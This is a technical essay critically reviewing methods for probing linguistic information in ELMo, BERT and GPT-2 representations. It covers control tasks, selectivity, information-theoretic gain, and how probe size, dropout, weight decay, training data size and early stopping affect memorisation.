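People who prefer simple or selective probes usually care about how easily information can be extracted. Pimentel and colleagues accept that syntactic information may be easier to extract from BERT than from the raw words, and that simple probes may show whether a network has arranged the information so that later computations can use it. But they argue that the number of layers in a probe is not an adequate definition of ease, and they don't offer another.

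"Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure" proposes control functions in place of control tasks. They keep the real labels and change the vectors. A control function first identifies which word a contextual vector belongs to, then replaces the vector with one that is the same wherever the word occurs. The gain is the information about the labels in the original vectors minus that in the replacements, and it measures what the context adds to the word itself.

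For English tags, the gain was 0.41 bits when the replacement vector only identified the word, and 0.16 bits when it came from fastText, a method that learns one vector per word from raw text. In theory the gain can't be negative, because the contextual vector already identifies the word. But the estimated gain over fastText was slightly below zero in six of the eleven languages, and lowest for Turkish, at −0.13 bits. With limited training data, the probes had learned more from the fastText vectors, even though these can't contain more information than the contextual ones. Pimentel and colleagues themselves say this shows the need to define ease of extraction.

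Selectivity compares how well a kind of probe learns the real labels with how well it learns arbitrary labels for the same words. This is relevant to how easily the probe can extract the real labels, but the result depends on the probe, the training data and the mix of words in the text.

### Zhu and Rudzicz's reply

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, used Pimentel and colleagues' own framework to defend Hewitt and Liang. They also argued that control tasks and control functions are equivalent ways of choosing a probe. Their derivation measures selectivity in cross-entropy instead of accuracy. A probe's loss on the real task is

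L = H(T) − I(T;R) + K

K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities of the labels and the probe's probabilities. It is the extra loss, in bits, that results when the probe's predictions fall short of the best possible predictions from these vectors. A low loss can come from a high I(T;R) or from a low K. Zhu and Rudzicz identify a high I(T;R) with a representation rich in knowledge and a low K with a probe that has learned the task, so they conclude that Hewitt and Liang's distinction is valid.

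The equation is correct, but it doesn't separate reading from memorising. K is low when the probe predicts almost as well as the vectors allow, whether the probe has memorised thousands of words or is a linear probe that reads a clearly marked difference between nouns and verbs. If Pimentel and colleagues are right that lossless representations all contain the same information about the labels, I(T;R) is the same for every layer. Any difference in loss between layers then comes from K, which depends on both the representation and the probe.

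Zhu and Rudzicz then write the same equation for the control task. If C is the control label, the loss is

L_C = H(C) − I(C;R) + K_C

A lower loss is better, so they subtract the real loss from the control loss:

L_C − L = I(T;R) − I(C;R) + H(C) − H(T) + K_C − K

H(C) and H(T) depend only on the labels, so they are constants. Zhu and Rudzicz also treat the control label as independent of the vector, which would make I(C;R) a constant too. That leaves the mutual information we wanted, with an error made up of the divergences K and K_C and constants. The error in Pimentel and colleagues' estimate of the gain is also made up of two such divergences, so Zhu and Rudzicz conclude that the two criteria differ only by irrelevant terms.

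### Control labels and vectors are not independent

Before the control labels are randomly drawn, the vectors contain no information about which label each word will get. But the probe trains after the draw. Once "love" has the label "preposition" everywhere, recognising "love" from its vector is enough to know its control label. Pimentel and colleagues prove that a vector determines its word type as long as no two vectors are identical. In that case, I(C;R) equals H(C), its maximum possible value, rather than zero. With 16 equally frequent labels, this is 4 bits.

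The measured accuracies are also evidence that control labels are not independent of the vectors. If they were independent, no probe could be expected to do better on held-out text than always giving the most common label. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe got 71.2 per cent of the control labels right.

An experiment by Li and colleagues shows this dependence clearly. They kept GPT-2 frozen and, instead of a separate probe, trained a prefix of 200 vectors that prompts the model to output the tag itself. Prompting reached 94.3 per cent accuracy on the real tags and 74.5 per cent on the control labels. Its selectivity was therefore 19.8 points, compared with 24.4 for their MLP and 40.8 for their linear probe. When they reset GPT-2's weights to random values, prompting's accuracy on the control labels fell to 7.7 per cent, barely above the 6.6 per cent from always giving the most common label.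 Prompting looks like the worst of the three methods when judged by selectivity, but the best when judged by how little it can learn from an untrained network.

The main formula keeps its form without independence if every representation under comparison preserves the word, because I(C;R) then always equals H(C), which is a constant. The serious problem is in Zhu and Rudzicz's argument that the remaining divergences are irrelevant. They assume that the control probe makes the same predictions whatever vector it receives, so that K_C depends only on the labels. But when the vector determines the word, K_C equals the control loss L_C, so it measures how far the probe falls short of perfect memorisation. Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks to measure this shortfall.

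They similarly assume that a control function's replacement vectors contain no information about the real tag. That would be true of pure noise, but Pimentel and colleagues' replacements preserve the word, and the word alone removes most of the uncertainty about an English tag.

The gain over word identity measures what context adds, while selectivity also depends on how the vectors arrange the words, so the two criteria can disagree. If each word's vector is the same in every context, the gain is zero, because the vectors contain nothing beyond the word. Selectivity can still be high if nouns and verbs form separate groups, because a linear probe can easily separate the groups but has trouble giving each word an arbitrary label.

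### How far the two criteria agree in practice

Zhu and Rudzicz also tested the equivalence on part-of-speech tagging in English, French and Spanish, with vectors from a multilingual version of BERT. They drew the random labels and vectors once, before all the experiments, and averaged each result over four seeds. They ranked more than 10,000 probe settings by selectivity and by gain, and compared the rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

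| Language | Selectivity (accuracy) and gain (loss) | Selectivity: accuracy and loss | Gain: accuracy and loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| French | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Spanish | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.13 |

The correlations of 0.16, 0.09 and 0.14 are too weak to support Zhu and Rudzicz's claim that the two criteria "highly agree", though with so many settings they are probably not accidental. If the scores followed a normal distribution, correlations of this size would mean that the criteria agree on the better of two random settings about 53 to 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

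Their argument rests on the other two columns, which they call strong baselines. These compare a criterion measured in accuracy with the same criterion measured in cross-entropy. The agreement in these columns is as low as that between selectivity and gain, although one would expect it to be high. Matching the baselines therefore doesn't show that selectivity and gain agree closely. Switching from accuracy to cross-entropy changes the ranking almost completely, even when the criterion stays the same.

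The reason may be that accuracy ignores how confident a probe is. A probe is right whether it gives the correct label a probability of 0.51 or 0.99, but its loss is 0.97 bits in the first case and 0.01 in the second. At a probability of 0.01, the loss is 6.6 bits. A probe that memorises is likely to make confident mistakes on new words, and these raise its loss far more than they lower its accuracy.

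This is also a problem for the derivation, which concerns a difference in cross-entropy, while Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as a difference in accuracy. If the two measures rank probes so differently, even a correct proof about the cross-entropy measure would establish little about the accuracy measure.

Some of the disagreement may be harmless, because many of the 10,000 settings may have had nearly equal scores and been ordered by small random differences. Such near-ties could explain a low correlation, but they aren't evidence that the two criteria agree closely. Belinkov's survey nevertheless cites the paper as showing that selectivity and gain are almost equivalent in theory and in practice. On these figures, a researcher who chooses a probe for its selectivity has little reason to expect it to rank well by gain too.

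## Selectivity of linear, bilinear and multi-layer probes

Hewitt and Liang compared three probes on each task, using ELMo1's vectors. MLP-1 has one hidden layer and MLP-2 has two. By default, each hidden layer had 1,000 units, and training did not use dropout, which randomly sets some inputs or hidden units to zero. The table gives accuracy in per cent on the Penn Treebank development set and selectivity in percentage points.

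| Task | Probe | Linguistic task accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | MLP-1 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech | MLP-2 | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Dependency edges | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependency edges | MLP-1 | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Dependency edges | MLP-2 | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

On tagging, replacing the linear probe with MLP-1 adds 0.1 points of accuracy on the real tags and 21.6 points on the control labels. Hewitt's post *Designing and Interpreting Probes* therefore warns that the gain on real tags may not reflect anything in the representation. A gain of one token in a thousand is also small enough to come from the probes' random starting weights.

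The 21.6-point gap in control accuracy understates the difference in memorisation, because each additional word that a probe memorises is rarer than the last and so raises accuracy by less. On the invented text with 10,000 word types described earlier, a probe would have to memorise about 4,400 words to reach a control accuracy of 92.8 per cent, compared with 390 for 71.2 per cent.

### Why hidden layers help a probe memorise

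Similar words tend to have similar vectors, but the control task gives them unrelated labels. Suppose one number in the vectors is 0 for "pond", 1 for "lake" and 2 for "sea". All three are singular nouns, so a linear probe can easily tag them correctly. In the control task, "pond" and "sea" might be labelled as prepositions and "lake" as a number.

If x is all that separates the three words, a linear probe can't learn these labels. Its score for each tag is a linear function of x, so the difference between two scores is too. To get all three words right, the score for "number" minus the score for "preposition" would have to be negative at x = 0, positive at x = 1 and negative again at x = 2, which no straight line can do.

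An MLP can do it with two hidden units, ReLU(x) and ReLU(x − 1). It can compute the score for "number" as

ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − 1)

This is 0 for "pond", 1 for "lake" and 0 for "sea". If "preposition" gets a constant score of 0.5, the MLP labels all three words correctly. It also works despite some variation between contexts, because it predicts "number" for any x between 0.5 and 1.5.

Real vectors have 1,024 numbers, so a linear probe can often find another direction that separates the words. But it has only one direction for each tag, and all the words that share a random label have to score highly along it. Hidden units let a multi-layer probe treat different regions of the vector space separately. This helps a lot when neighbouring words have unrelated labels, but not much when they mostly share a part of speech.

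Pimentel and colleagues cite a classic result that an MLP with a single hidden layer can represent any function on a bounded range of inputs, though it may need very many units. On tagging, adding a second hidden layer raised control accuracy by only 0.4 points.

### Counting the weights

The sizes of the tagging probes follow from the 1,024 numbers in each ELMo vector, the 1,000 hidden units and the 45 tags. The counts below include one constant for each hidden unit and each tag.

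| Probe | Weight matrices | Total weights |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1,024 × 45 | 46,125 |
| MLP-1 | 1,024 × 1,000 and 1,000 × 45 | 1,070,045 |
| MLP-2 | 1,024 × 1,000, 1,000 × 1,000 and 1,000 × 45 | 2,071,045 |

The training sentences contain a little over 40,000 word types. The linear probe has about one weight per word type, MLP-1 about 25 and MLP-2 about 50. With about 25 weights per word type, MLP-1 can unsurprisingly learn most of the random labels. It is less obvious how the linear probe gets 71.2 per cent of them right with about one weight per word type.

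One reason is that a few frequent words make up most of the text. The other is that a linear probe can store arbitrary labels for many words when the vectors are long. Suppose that each word had a single vector, and that no vector was a weighted sum of the others. Up to 1,024 words can have such vectors in 1,024 dimensions, and there is then a matrix A that gives every word exactly the scores we choose. A linear probe could therefore assign any labels to 1,000 words, enough for a control accuracy of 80 per cent on the invented text.

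ELMo gives a word a different vector in each context, so the probe has to assign the same label to many vectors, which makes the task harder. But the task is also easier in one respect, because the correct label only needs the highest score, not an exact value. The calculation can't predict 71.2 per cent, but it shows that a control accuracy this high doesn't require a hidden layer.

### The bilinear probe

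In their text, Hewitt and Liang report selectivities of 16.7 for the bilinear probe and 1.3 for MLP-2 with default settings, but their results table lists these values under probes trained with dropout. The default values are 6.6 for the bilinear probe and 1.9 for MLP-2. The accuracies confirm the bilinear value (89.0 − 82.4 = 6.6), as does the repeat result mentioned earlier.

The correction matters because 16.7 would make the bilinear probe look much more selective than any of the MLPs, while 6.6 is only about two points above MLP-1 on tagging. In the abstract of the published paper, Hewitt and Liang conclude that popular probes on ELMo are not selective, and this also describes the bilinear probe with default settings fairly well.

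The bilinear probe's size helps to explain this. The probe has no hidden layer, but its matrix has a row and a column for each of the 1,024 numbers in a vector. That makes about 1.05 million weights, nearly as many as MLP-1 has for tagging.

We can't compare 82.4 per cent directly with the linear probe's 71.2, because guessing is right more often on the dependency control. If a probe knows the answer for a share k of the tokens and guesses the rest correctly at a rate g, its accuracy is k + (1 − k)g, so

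k = (accuracy − g) / (1 − g)

With g at 13 per cent for tagging and a third for dependencies, k is 67 per cent for the linear probe on tagging and 74 per cent for the bilinear probe on dependencies. For MLP-1, k is 92 per cent on tagging and 90 per cent on dependencies. The bilinear probe thus appears to memorise somewhat more than the linear probe, but less than either MLP.

MLP-1 is about equally accurate on the two control tasks, with or without this adjustment. Its selectivity is 5.2 points lower on dependencies, and 5.0 of those points come from its lower accuracy on the real task. The negative value therefore arises because dependency edges are harder to predict than tags, not because MLP-1 memorises more.

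### What MLPs gain on dependency edges

On the real dependency edge task, MLP-1 is 3.3 points more accurate than the bilinear probe and MLP-2 is 4.9 points more accurate, which means they make 30 and 45 per cent fewer errors, respectively. Hewitt and Liang infer that a bilinear function can't extract some of the syntactic information in ELMo1, whereas a linear function can extract much of the part-of-speech information.

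Distance is a simple example of something that a bilinear probe may miss. A word's head is often nearby, so it would help to prefer close candidates. Suppose that each vector contains the word's position, p_i for the word itself and p_j for a candidate head. An MLP can compute the distance between them with two hidden units:

|p_j − p_i| = ReLU(p_j − p_i) + ReLU(p_i − p_j)

A bilinear probe can only multiply numbers from one vector by numbers from the other and add up the results. It therefore can't use the squared distance, p_j² − 2p_i p_j + p_i², to choose between candidates unless each candidate's vector already contains p_j². The other two terms are not a problem, because the middle one is a product of the required kind and p_i² is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't affect the choice.

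Better memorisation could also explain part of the gain, because MLP-1's control accuracy is 10.6 points above the bilinear probe's. It is a less likely explanation for the difference between the two MLPs. MLP-2 is 1.6 points more accurate than MLP-1 on the real task, but 1.0 point less accurate on the control, where a probe has to memorise the rules assigned to single words.

The dependency control doesn't rule out other kinds of memorisation. These probes receive two vectors at once, so they might learn that a particular verb often takes a particular noun as its object. The control gives each word a rule that doesn't depend on the identity of the other word, so it doesn't test how well a probe can memorise pairs of words.

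Even if none of the gain comes from memorisation, we can describe it either as the probe finding information that ELMo encodes non-linearly or as the probe learning part of the task. In the distance example, the representation provides the positions, but the probe subtracts them and learns from the labelled sentences that heads tend to be close. I think the first description is fair if later layers of the network could perform the same simple step, but we can't determine from accuracy and selectivity whether they do. A researcher who avoids MLPs on dependency edges will still miss something that ELMo's vectors make available, which is not a serious risk on tagging.

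### Different mistakes

The linear probe and MLP-1 have nearly the same tagging accuracy but make different mistakes. Hewitt and Liang trained ten probes of each kind with default settings, combined the results by kind, and looked at which tags the probes confused.

MLP-1 was slightly better than the linear probe on many tags. The largest part of its advantage came from distinguishing adjectives from nouns before another noun. This distinction is subtle because English allows both in that position. In "rental equipment", for example, MLP-1 correctly tagged "rental" as an adjective, following the treebank, while the linear probe tagged it as a noun.

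The linear probe was substantially better than MLP-1 at recognising singular proper nouns (NNP). MLP-1 often mislabelled those ending in "-s" as plural proper nouns (NNPS), such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", "Operations" in "Cara Operations Co." and the company name "Dataproducts".

Hewitt and Liang hypothesize that MLP-1 separately detects that a word is a proper noun and that it looks plural, then combines these features into NNPS. The linear probe would be less able to combine them. If so, MLP-1, the less selective probe, would be a less faithful guide to ELMo, because it would make a fine distinction by combining features that ELMo represents separately.

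The hypothesis is plausible but incomplete, since a linear probe can combine two such features as well. Let p be 1 for proper nouns and −1 for common nouns, and let s be 1 for words that look plural and −1 for the others. These linear scores always give the highest value to the tag that matches both features:

| Tag | Meaning | Score |
|---|---|---|
| NNPS | plural proper noun | p + s |
| NNP | singular proper noun | p − s |
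| NNS | plural common noun | −p + s |
| NN | singular common noun | −p − s |

A linear probe with these scores would make the same mistake on "Systems". The hypothesis holds only if ELMo encodes the plural look of proper nouns in a way that MLP-1 can use more easily than the linear probe can. Hewitt and Liang did not test this.

Pimentel and colleagues argue that errors like these are instead a reason to use the best probe available, because a more accurate probe is less likely to lead to a misinterpretation of what the representation encodes. They expect selective probes to cause more misinterpretation, since complex probes are more accurate overall.

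This argument has very little support on tagging, where the linear probe makes about 28 mistakes per 1,000 tokens and MLP-1 about 27. It also assumes that a probe that gives the correct tag has read it from the vector. If MLP-1 has memorised from the labelled sentences that "rental" is usually an adjective, its correct answer is not evidence of whether ELMo makes the distinction.

But the errors don't establish Hewitt and Liang's view either. MLP-1's better results on adjectives could come from information that ELMo encodes non-linearly, in which case the linear probe would be less faithful. One could test this by comparing the probes on adjectives that never occur in the training sentences. If MLP-1 kept its advantage there, memorising individual words couldn't be the reason.

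### When a control probe wins without memorising words

Control accuracy can exceed real accuracy for reasons other than heavy memorisation, the explanation that MLP-1's result on dependency edges might suggest. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) found the same pattern for a different reason in a study of function vectors. A function vector is a direction that researchers add to a language model's internal vectors to make the model perform a task, such as naming a country's capital. The study used MLP probes to check whether the answers to such tasks were already present in the model's vectors.

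The study covered twelve tasks and six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. Each probe had one hidden layer of 1,024 units and scored every word in the model's vocabulary. Nadaf counted a probe's output as correct if the right answer was among its ten highest-scoring words.

In one task, probes predicted an object's typical colour. They got 82 to 88 per cent of the real colours right, while the control probes got 88 to 99 per cent of the random colours right. Selectivity was therefore negative for all six models, ranging from −5 to −10 points.

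Nadaf gave each object a random colour from the task's set of about eight and kept that colour across eight phrasings of the question. This resembles a control task with objects in place of word types. But Nadaf trained the probes on 80 per cent of the objects and tested them on the rest, so memorising colours could not help them on the test objects.

The control probes did well because the scoring allowed ten guesses and there were only about eight colours. A probe can get nearly every answer right by ranking the colours above all other words, without using any information about the object. Nadaf gives essentially this explanation, and rightly does not treat 88 per cent as evidence that the vectors contain the object's colour.

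Nadaf goes too far in also taking the result as evidence that the probes could not recover the colour. The study counted an answer as decodable only if selectivity was at least 5 points. On three of the models, the control probe scored 95.6, 96.3 and 98.5 per cent, so even a probe that got every real colour right would have failed. The test also used only 17 objects (20 per cent of 85), so each object was worth 5.9 points and the negative selectivities amount to one or two objects.

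The same method worked better on tasks with more possible answers. When the task was to give a word's first letter, the probe for one of the Gemma models scored 91 per cent and its control scored 35 per cent. For colours, counting only the probe's first choice would have made guessing much less successful, so any real difference between the probe and its control could have shown in the scores.

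## Effects of rank, dropout and other limits on the probe

Hewitt and Liang's default probes are large, with 1,000 units in each hidden layer of an MLP and no penalty on large weights. To find out whether more restricted probes memorise less, they changed one setting at a time and retrained the probes on both the real and the control labels. They tried five kinds of limit on probes of ELMo1: lower rank or fewer hidden units, dropout, weight decay, fewer training sentences, and stopping training early. A good limit lowers control accuracy a lot while barely lowering accuracy on the real task.

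### Rank and hidden size

The rank of a linear probe's matrix A is the number of independent directions in the vector that can affect the scores. To keep the rank at or below a chosen number ℓ, Hewitt and Liang wrote the matrix as a product:

A = LR

R is an ℓ × 1,024 matrix, and L is a 45 × ℓ matrix. R reduces a token's vector to ℓ numbers, and L computes all 45 scores from these. With ℓ = 2, two tokens that R maps to the same pair of numbers get the same tag, however much their vectors differ. Training adjusts L and R directly.

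In a linear tagging probe, the matrix A has 45 rows, one for each tag, so its rank can't exceed 45. The default setting, which the paper calls rank 1,000, therefore doesn't restrict the probe. Hewitt and Liang tried ranks of 2, 4, 10 and 45 for tagging, but 45 allows the same functions as the default.

The bilinear probe's matrix has 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns, so its rank can be as high as 1,024. Writing the matrix as a product LR, where L has ℓ columns and R has ℓ rows, limits the rank to ℓ. The probe then reduces each of the two word vectors to ℓ numbers, multiplies them in pairs and adds up the results. For dependency edges, Hewitt and Liang tried ranks of 5, 10, 50 and 100. At rank 50, the probe has about 102,000 weights instead of 1.05 million.

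For the MLPs, ℓ is the number of units in each hidden layer. Hewitt and Liang could have kept 1,000 hidden units and restricted the rank of the matrices instead, but they reasoned that everyone who trains an MLP has to choose a hidden size anyway. A hidden layer of 10 units limits both how many directions the probe can read from the vector and how many non-linear units it can use, so these experiments can't show which limit matters more.

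Small probes did very well on tagging. Hewitt and Liang chose one setting by hand for each probe, looking for high accuracy together with high selectivity:

| Tagging probe | Linguistic task accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity | Default selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 | 26.0 |
| MLP-1 | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 | 4.5 |
| MLP-2 | 97.2 | 81.7 | 15.4 | 4.2 |

MLP-1 lost 0.1 points of accuracy on the real tags and 12.2 points on the control labels. On the invented text with 10,000 word types, this would mean that MLP-1 memorises about 1,100 words instead of 4,400. The linear probe would memorise about 170 instead of 390.

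The paper is inconsistent about the size of the tuned MLPs. According to the table's caption, all three tagging probes used rank 10, which for an MLP means 10 hidden units, but the text gives 10 for the linear probe and 45 for the MLPs. The caption is probably right, because elsewhere in the paper Hewitt and Liang recommend a hidden size of 10 for tagging, and Hewitt's post *Designing and Interpreting Probes* describes 10-dimensional MLPs as accurate and much more selective.

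If so, the tuned linear probe and the tuned MLP-1 are almost the same size, with 10,735 and 10,745 weights. The MLP has ten extra constants and a ReLU between its two matrices, and its control accuracy is 16.6 points higher. It also memorises more than the default linear probe, which has over four times as many weights and a control accuracy of 71.2 per cent. An MLP with 45 hidden units would be about as large as the default linear probe and would still memorise more. The number of weights is therefore a poor guide to how much a probe can memorise.

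Hewitt and Liang conclude that probes with a few hundred hidden units or more are needlessly large. This is well supported for tagging, although a linear probe is still the best choice there because, even without tuning, it is as accurate as the tuned MLPs and about ten points more selective. On dependency edges, they found that limiting MLPs to 50 hidden units made them more selective while keeping accuracy high, but MLP-2's accuracy fell from 93.9 to 92.8 per cent, which means it made about 18 per cent more errors.

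The tuned results are also slightly inflated, because Hewitt and Liang used the same development set to choose the settings and report the results. This can't explain a 12-point gain, but it could matter for a one-point gain.

### Dropout

Dropout sets each number to zero with probability p at every training step. The usual implementation divides the remaining numbers by 1 − p to keep the average the same, and uses all the numbers during evaluation. Hewitt and Liang applied dropout to the input of every probe and, in the MLPs, to the output of each hidden layer. They chose it because it was the most popular way to restrict probes at the time.

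The table shows what happened when they raised p from 0 to 0.4.

| Task | Probe | Linguistic task accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 → 97.1 | 71.2 → 67.3 | 26.0 → 29.8 |
| Part of speech | MLP-1 | 97.3 → 97.5 | 92.8 → 93.4 | 4.5 → 4.1 |
| Part of speech | MLP-2 | 97.3 → 97.4 | 93.2 → 94.1 | 4.2 → 3.4 |
| Dependency edges | Bilinear | 89.0 → 90.4 | 82.4 → 73.7 | 6.6 → 16.7 |
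| Dependency edges | MLP-1 | 92.3 → 93.8 | 93.0 → 93.1 | −0.7 → 0.7 |
| Dependency edges | MLP-2 | 93.9 → 94.7 | 92.0 → 93.5 | 1.9 → 1.3 |

Dropout didn't make the tagging MLPs more selective. Their selectivity fell, but the decreases are small enough to be partly chance, so they don't establish that dropout makes MLPs less selective. The gains in selectivity for the linear and bilinear probes are much larger than these decreases, at 3.8 and 10.1 points. The bilinear probe also became more accurate on the real task, while its control accuracy fell by 8.7 points.

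Hewitt and Liang also tried dropout rates of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.8. On tagging, no broad range of rates gave MLPs that were both accurate and selective. On dependency edges, a rate of 0.6 made MLP-2 more selective, but not MLP-1. The abstract's claim that dropout is ineffective for MLPs is therefore fair as a general rule, but it doesn't apply to simpler probes.

Why would dropout affect the two kinds of probe differently? One hypothesis is that it mainly disrupts distinctions that depend on a few numbers. Suppose a probe computes a score by multiplying each input h_j by a weight a_j and adding up the results. Dropout on the inputs gives this score a variance of

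(p / (1 − p)) · Σ a_j² h_j²

Suppose the vectors mark nouns in 100 numbers, all equal to 1, and the probe gives each a weight of 0.01. With dropout at p = 0.4, the score is 1 on average and its standard deviation is 0.08. If the score depended on a single number with a weight of 1, the average would be the same but the standard deviation would be 0.82. If ELMo marks parts of speech in many numbers, but the difference between "pond" and "lake" in only a few, dropout would lower the probe's accuracy more on random labels than on real tags.

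This can't be the whole explanation, because the MLPs receive the same noisy inputs. Perhaps an MLP with 1,000 hidden units can separate the random labels so widely that the noise rarely changes its predictions. Training 10-unit MLPs with dropout could test this. If spare capacity makes the large MLPs robust to the noise, dropout should lower the control accuracy of the small ones.

### Generalising to new sentences

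Researchers normally use dropout and similar methods to reduce overfitting. A probe that overfits does much better on its training sentences than on new ones, and the difference between the two accuracies is its generalisation gap. Hewitt and Liang found that closing this gap isn't enough to prevent memorisation and make a probe selective.

Dropout can improve a probe's accuracy on the control task because each word keeps its control label in new sentences. A probe can fail on a new occurrence of "love" because it has learned details of the training sentences that don't apply to the new one. When dropout makes the probe rely on what all the vectors of "love" have in common, the probe gets better at recognising the word, and so at predicting its control label.

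For example, suppose an MLP gets 100 per cent of the control labels right in training and 93 per cent on new sentences, and a limit on the probe changes these accuracies to 97 and 94 per cent. The gap shrinks from 7 points to 3, but control accuracy on new sentences rises by one point. Selectivity therefore falls unless accuracy on the real task also rises by at least one point.

This fits the results for dropout, which raised the control accuracy of all four MLPs on held-out sentences. Accuracy on the real task usually rose too, so whether selectivity rose or fell depended on which gained more. On dependency edges, MLP-1 gained 1.5 points on the real task and 0.1 on the control, while MLP-2 gained 0.8 and 1.5.

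Memorised labels only help a probe on the test set if the same units also occur in the training set. In some of their experiments, Wang and colleagues probed for properties of n-grams, which are sequences of n words, and put different n-grams in the training and test sets. The control probes could not predict labels for n-grams outside the training set, and the probes' R² stayed below zero throughout.

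### Weight decay

Weight decay adds a penalty to the training loss that grows with the square of each weight. A large weight therefore has to reduce the prediction error enough to offset its penalty.

Random labels tend to require large weights because they often differ between very similar words. In the earlier example, an MLP separated "lake" from "pond" and "sea" with the score ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − 1). If "pond", "lake" and "sea" were at 0, 0.1 and 0.2 instead of 0, 1 and 2, the same separation between the labels would require

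10 ReLU(x) − 20 ReLU(x − 0.1)

The weights in this score are ten times as large. Real tags require fewer sharp distinctions, so a moderate penalty on large weights should make memorisation harder without much effect on tagging.

Hewitt and Liang tried penalty constants of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10. They found that the right constant could make probes both accurate and selective, especially for dependency edges, but it was hard to know in advance which constant to use. They didn't divide the penalty by the number of examples in a training batch, so their values don't carry over directly to software that does.

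These are the probes they selected for dependency edges:

| Probe | Setting | Linguistic task accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilinear | Weight decay 0.01 | 91.0 | 83.1 | 7.9 |
| MLP-1 | Weight decay 0.1 | 90.5 | 84.3 | 6.2 |
| MLP-2 | 50 units per hidden layer | 92.8 | 89.8 | 3.0 |

The settings come from the table's caption. According to the text, MLP-2 also used weight decay of 0.1, but the caption is more specific and fits the paper's advice to use 50 hidden units for this task.

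For MLP-1, weight decay worked as intended. It lowered control accuracy by 8.7 points and real-task accuracy by 1.8, so selectivity rose from −0.7 to 6.2. The bilinear probe's control accuracy rose by 0.7 points, so weight decay did not make it memorise less. Its selectivity rose by 1.3 points only because its real-task accuracy rose by 2.0. Some of that gain may be chance, since the repeat run with default settings was also 0.7 points more accurate.

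In Hewitt and Liang's results, the bilinear probe with dropout of 0.4 had a selectivity of 16.7, compared with 7.9 for the version they selected, and its accuracy was only 0.6 points lower. This contradicts their statement that in all cases the right choice of probe gives considerably higher selectivity than dropout or no limit. For most purposes, I think the version with dropout is the better probe.

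The selected MLP-1 is also hard to justify, since it is less accurate and less selective than the selected bilinear probe. Hewitt and Liang's conclusion that MLPs remain the most accurate probes for dependency edges after tuning therefore depends on MLP-2. Its accuracy at identifying the correct heads is 1.8 points higher than the bilinear probe's, but its control accuracy is 6.7 points higher.

### Fewer training sentences

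Hewitt and Liang also reduced the training text from 39,832 sentences to 4,000 (about 10 per cent) and to 400 (about 1 per cent), because they expected a probe to need fewer examples to learn general rules than to memorise labels. A few hundred sentences might be enough for a probe to learn what nouns have in common, but it can't learn the random label of a word that never occurs in them.

The training-set sizes came from a 2018 study by Kelly Zhang and Samuel Bowman that compared trained and untrained networks. Probes given all the training data tagged almost as accurately from an untrained contextual layer as from a trained one, but with less data the trained network was clearly better.

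Training on fewer sentences made tagging probes more selective while keeping their accuracy high, but it significantly lowered the accuracy of dependency edge probes on the real task. A probe for edges has to learn how pairs of words relate, and 400 sentences contain few examples of most constructions.

This limit differs from the others because it also lowers the highest possible control accuracy. The table uses the same invented text with 10,000 word types, with 24 words in each sentence. It shows how many evaluation tokens would be new to the probe, and how accurate a perfect memoriser would be if it guessed the labels of new words correctly 13 per cent of the time.

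| Training sentences | New evaluation tokens | Highest control accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 39,832 | almost none | almost 100% |
| 4,000 | 2% | 98% |
| 400 | 19% | 84% |

With 400 sentences, control accuracy falls by about 16 points even if the probe memorises every word it sees. The treebank has more than 40,000 word types, so the real effect would probably be larger. A rise in selectivity therefore doesn't mean the probe has become worse at memorising.

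The rise still means something, though. A probe that correctly tags words it has never seen can't have memorised their tags, so it must be using something they share with other words, such as their form or context. It may have learned to do this from the labelled sentences.

### Stopping early

The default limit of 100,000 steps is about 40 passes through the training text. Hewitt and Liang also tried limits of 50,000, 25,000, 12,500, 6,000, 3,000 and 1,500 steps. At 1,500 steps, the probe has been trained on about 60 per cent of the sentences, once each.

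Stopping training early had little effect on selectivity for tagging, but it made the MLPs more selective on dependency edges. Hewitt and Liang's general summary lists early stopping with dropout among the methods that didn't work, which understates its effect on edges.

Word frequencies may explain why limiting training to 1,500 steps did so little for tagging. With 24 words per sentence, 1,500 steps cover about 570,000 tokens. A word that makes up one in 10,000 tokens would occur about 57 times, often enough for a probe to learn its label. Much rarer words are hard to memorise in so few steps, but each contributes little to control accuracy.

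### A sweep on multilingual BERT

Zhu and Rudzicz's experiment comparing selectivity with gain also partially replicates these results on multilingual BERT. It covered more than 10,000 settings, with linear probes and MLPs of various sizes. The tagsets for English, French and Spanish had 15 to 17 tags, and the training texts ranged from 177,000 to 341,000 tokens.

Zhu and Rudzicz varied the number of hidden layers and units, the weight decay (0, 0.01, 0.1 and 1) and the maximum number of training steps (from 1,500 to no limit). They also tried six values, from 0.000003 to 0.0001, for the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the weights. They do not list dropout or the number of training sentences among the settings they varied, so their experiments do not test Hewitt and Liang's findings on those two limits.

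Zhu and Rudzicz drew several rules of thumb from the results:

- Smaller probes are usually better, but not the smallest. Without weight decay, probes with one hidden layer of 40 to 80 units did better than simpler ones, including linear probes.
- A small weight decay, such as 0.01, is better than a larger one.
- Stopping before 24,000 steps can make a probe worse, but training for much longer brings little improvement.

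A "better" probe here is one that scores higher on selectivity and on gain. The rules match Hewitt and Liang's conclusions that very large MLPs are unnecessary and that small amounts of weight decay can help. They do not match the conclusion about linear probes, which were clearly the most selective on ELMo1.

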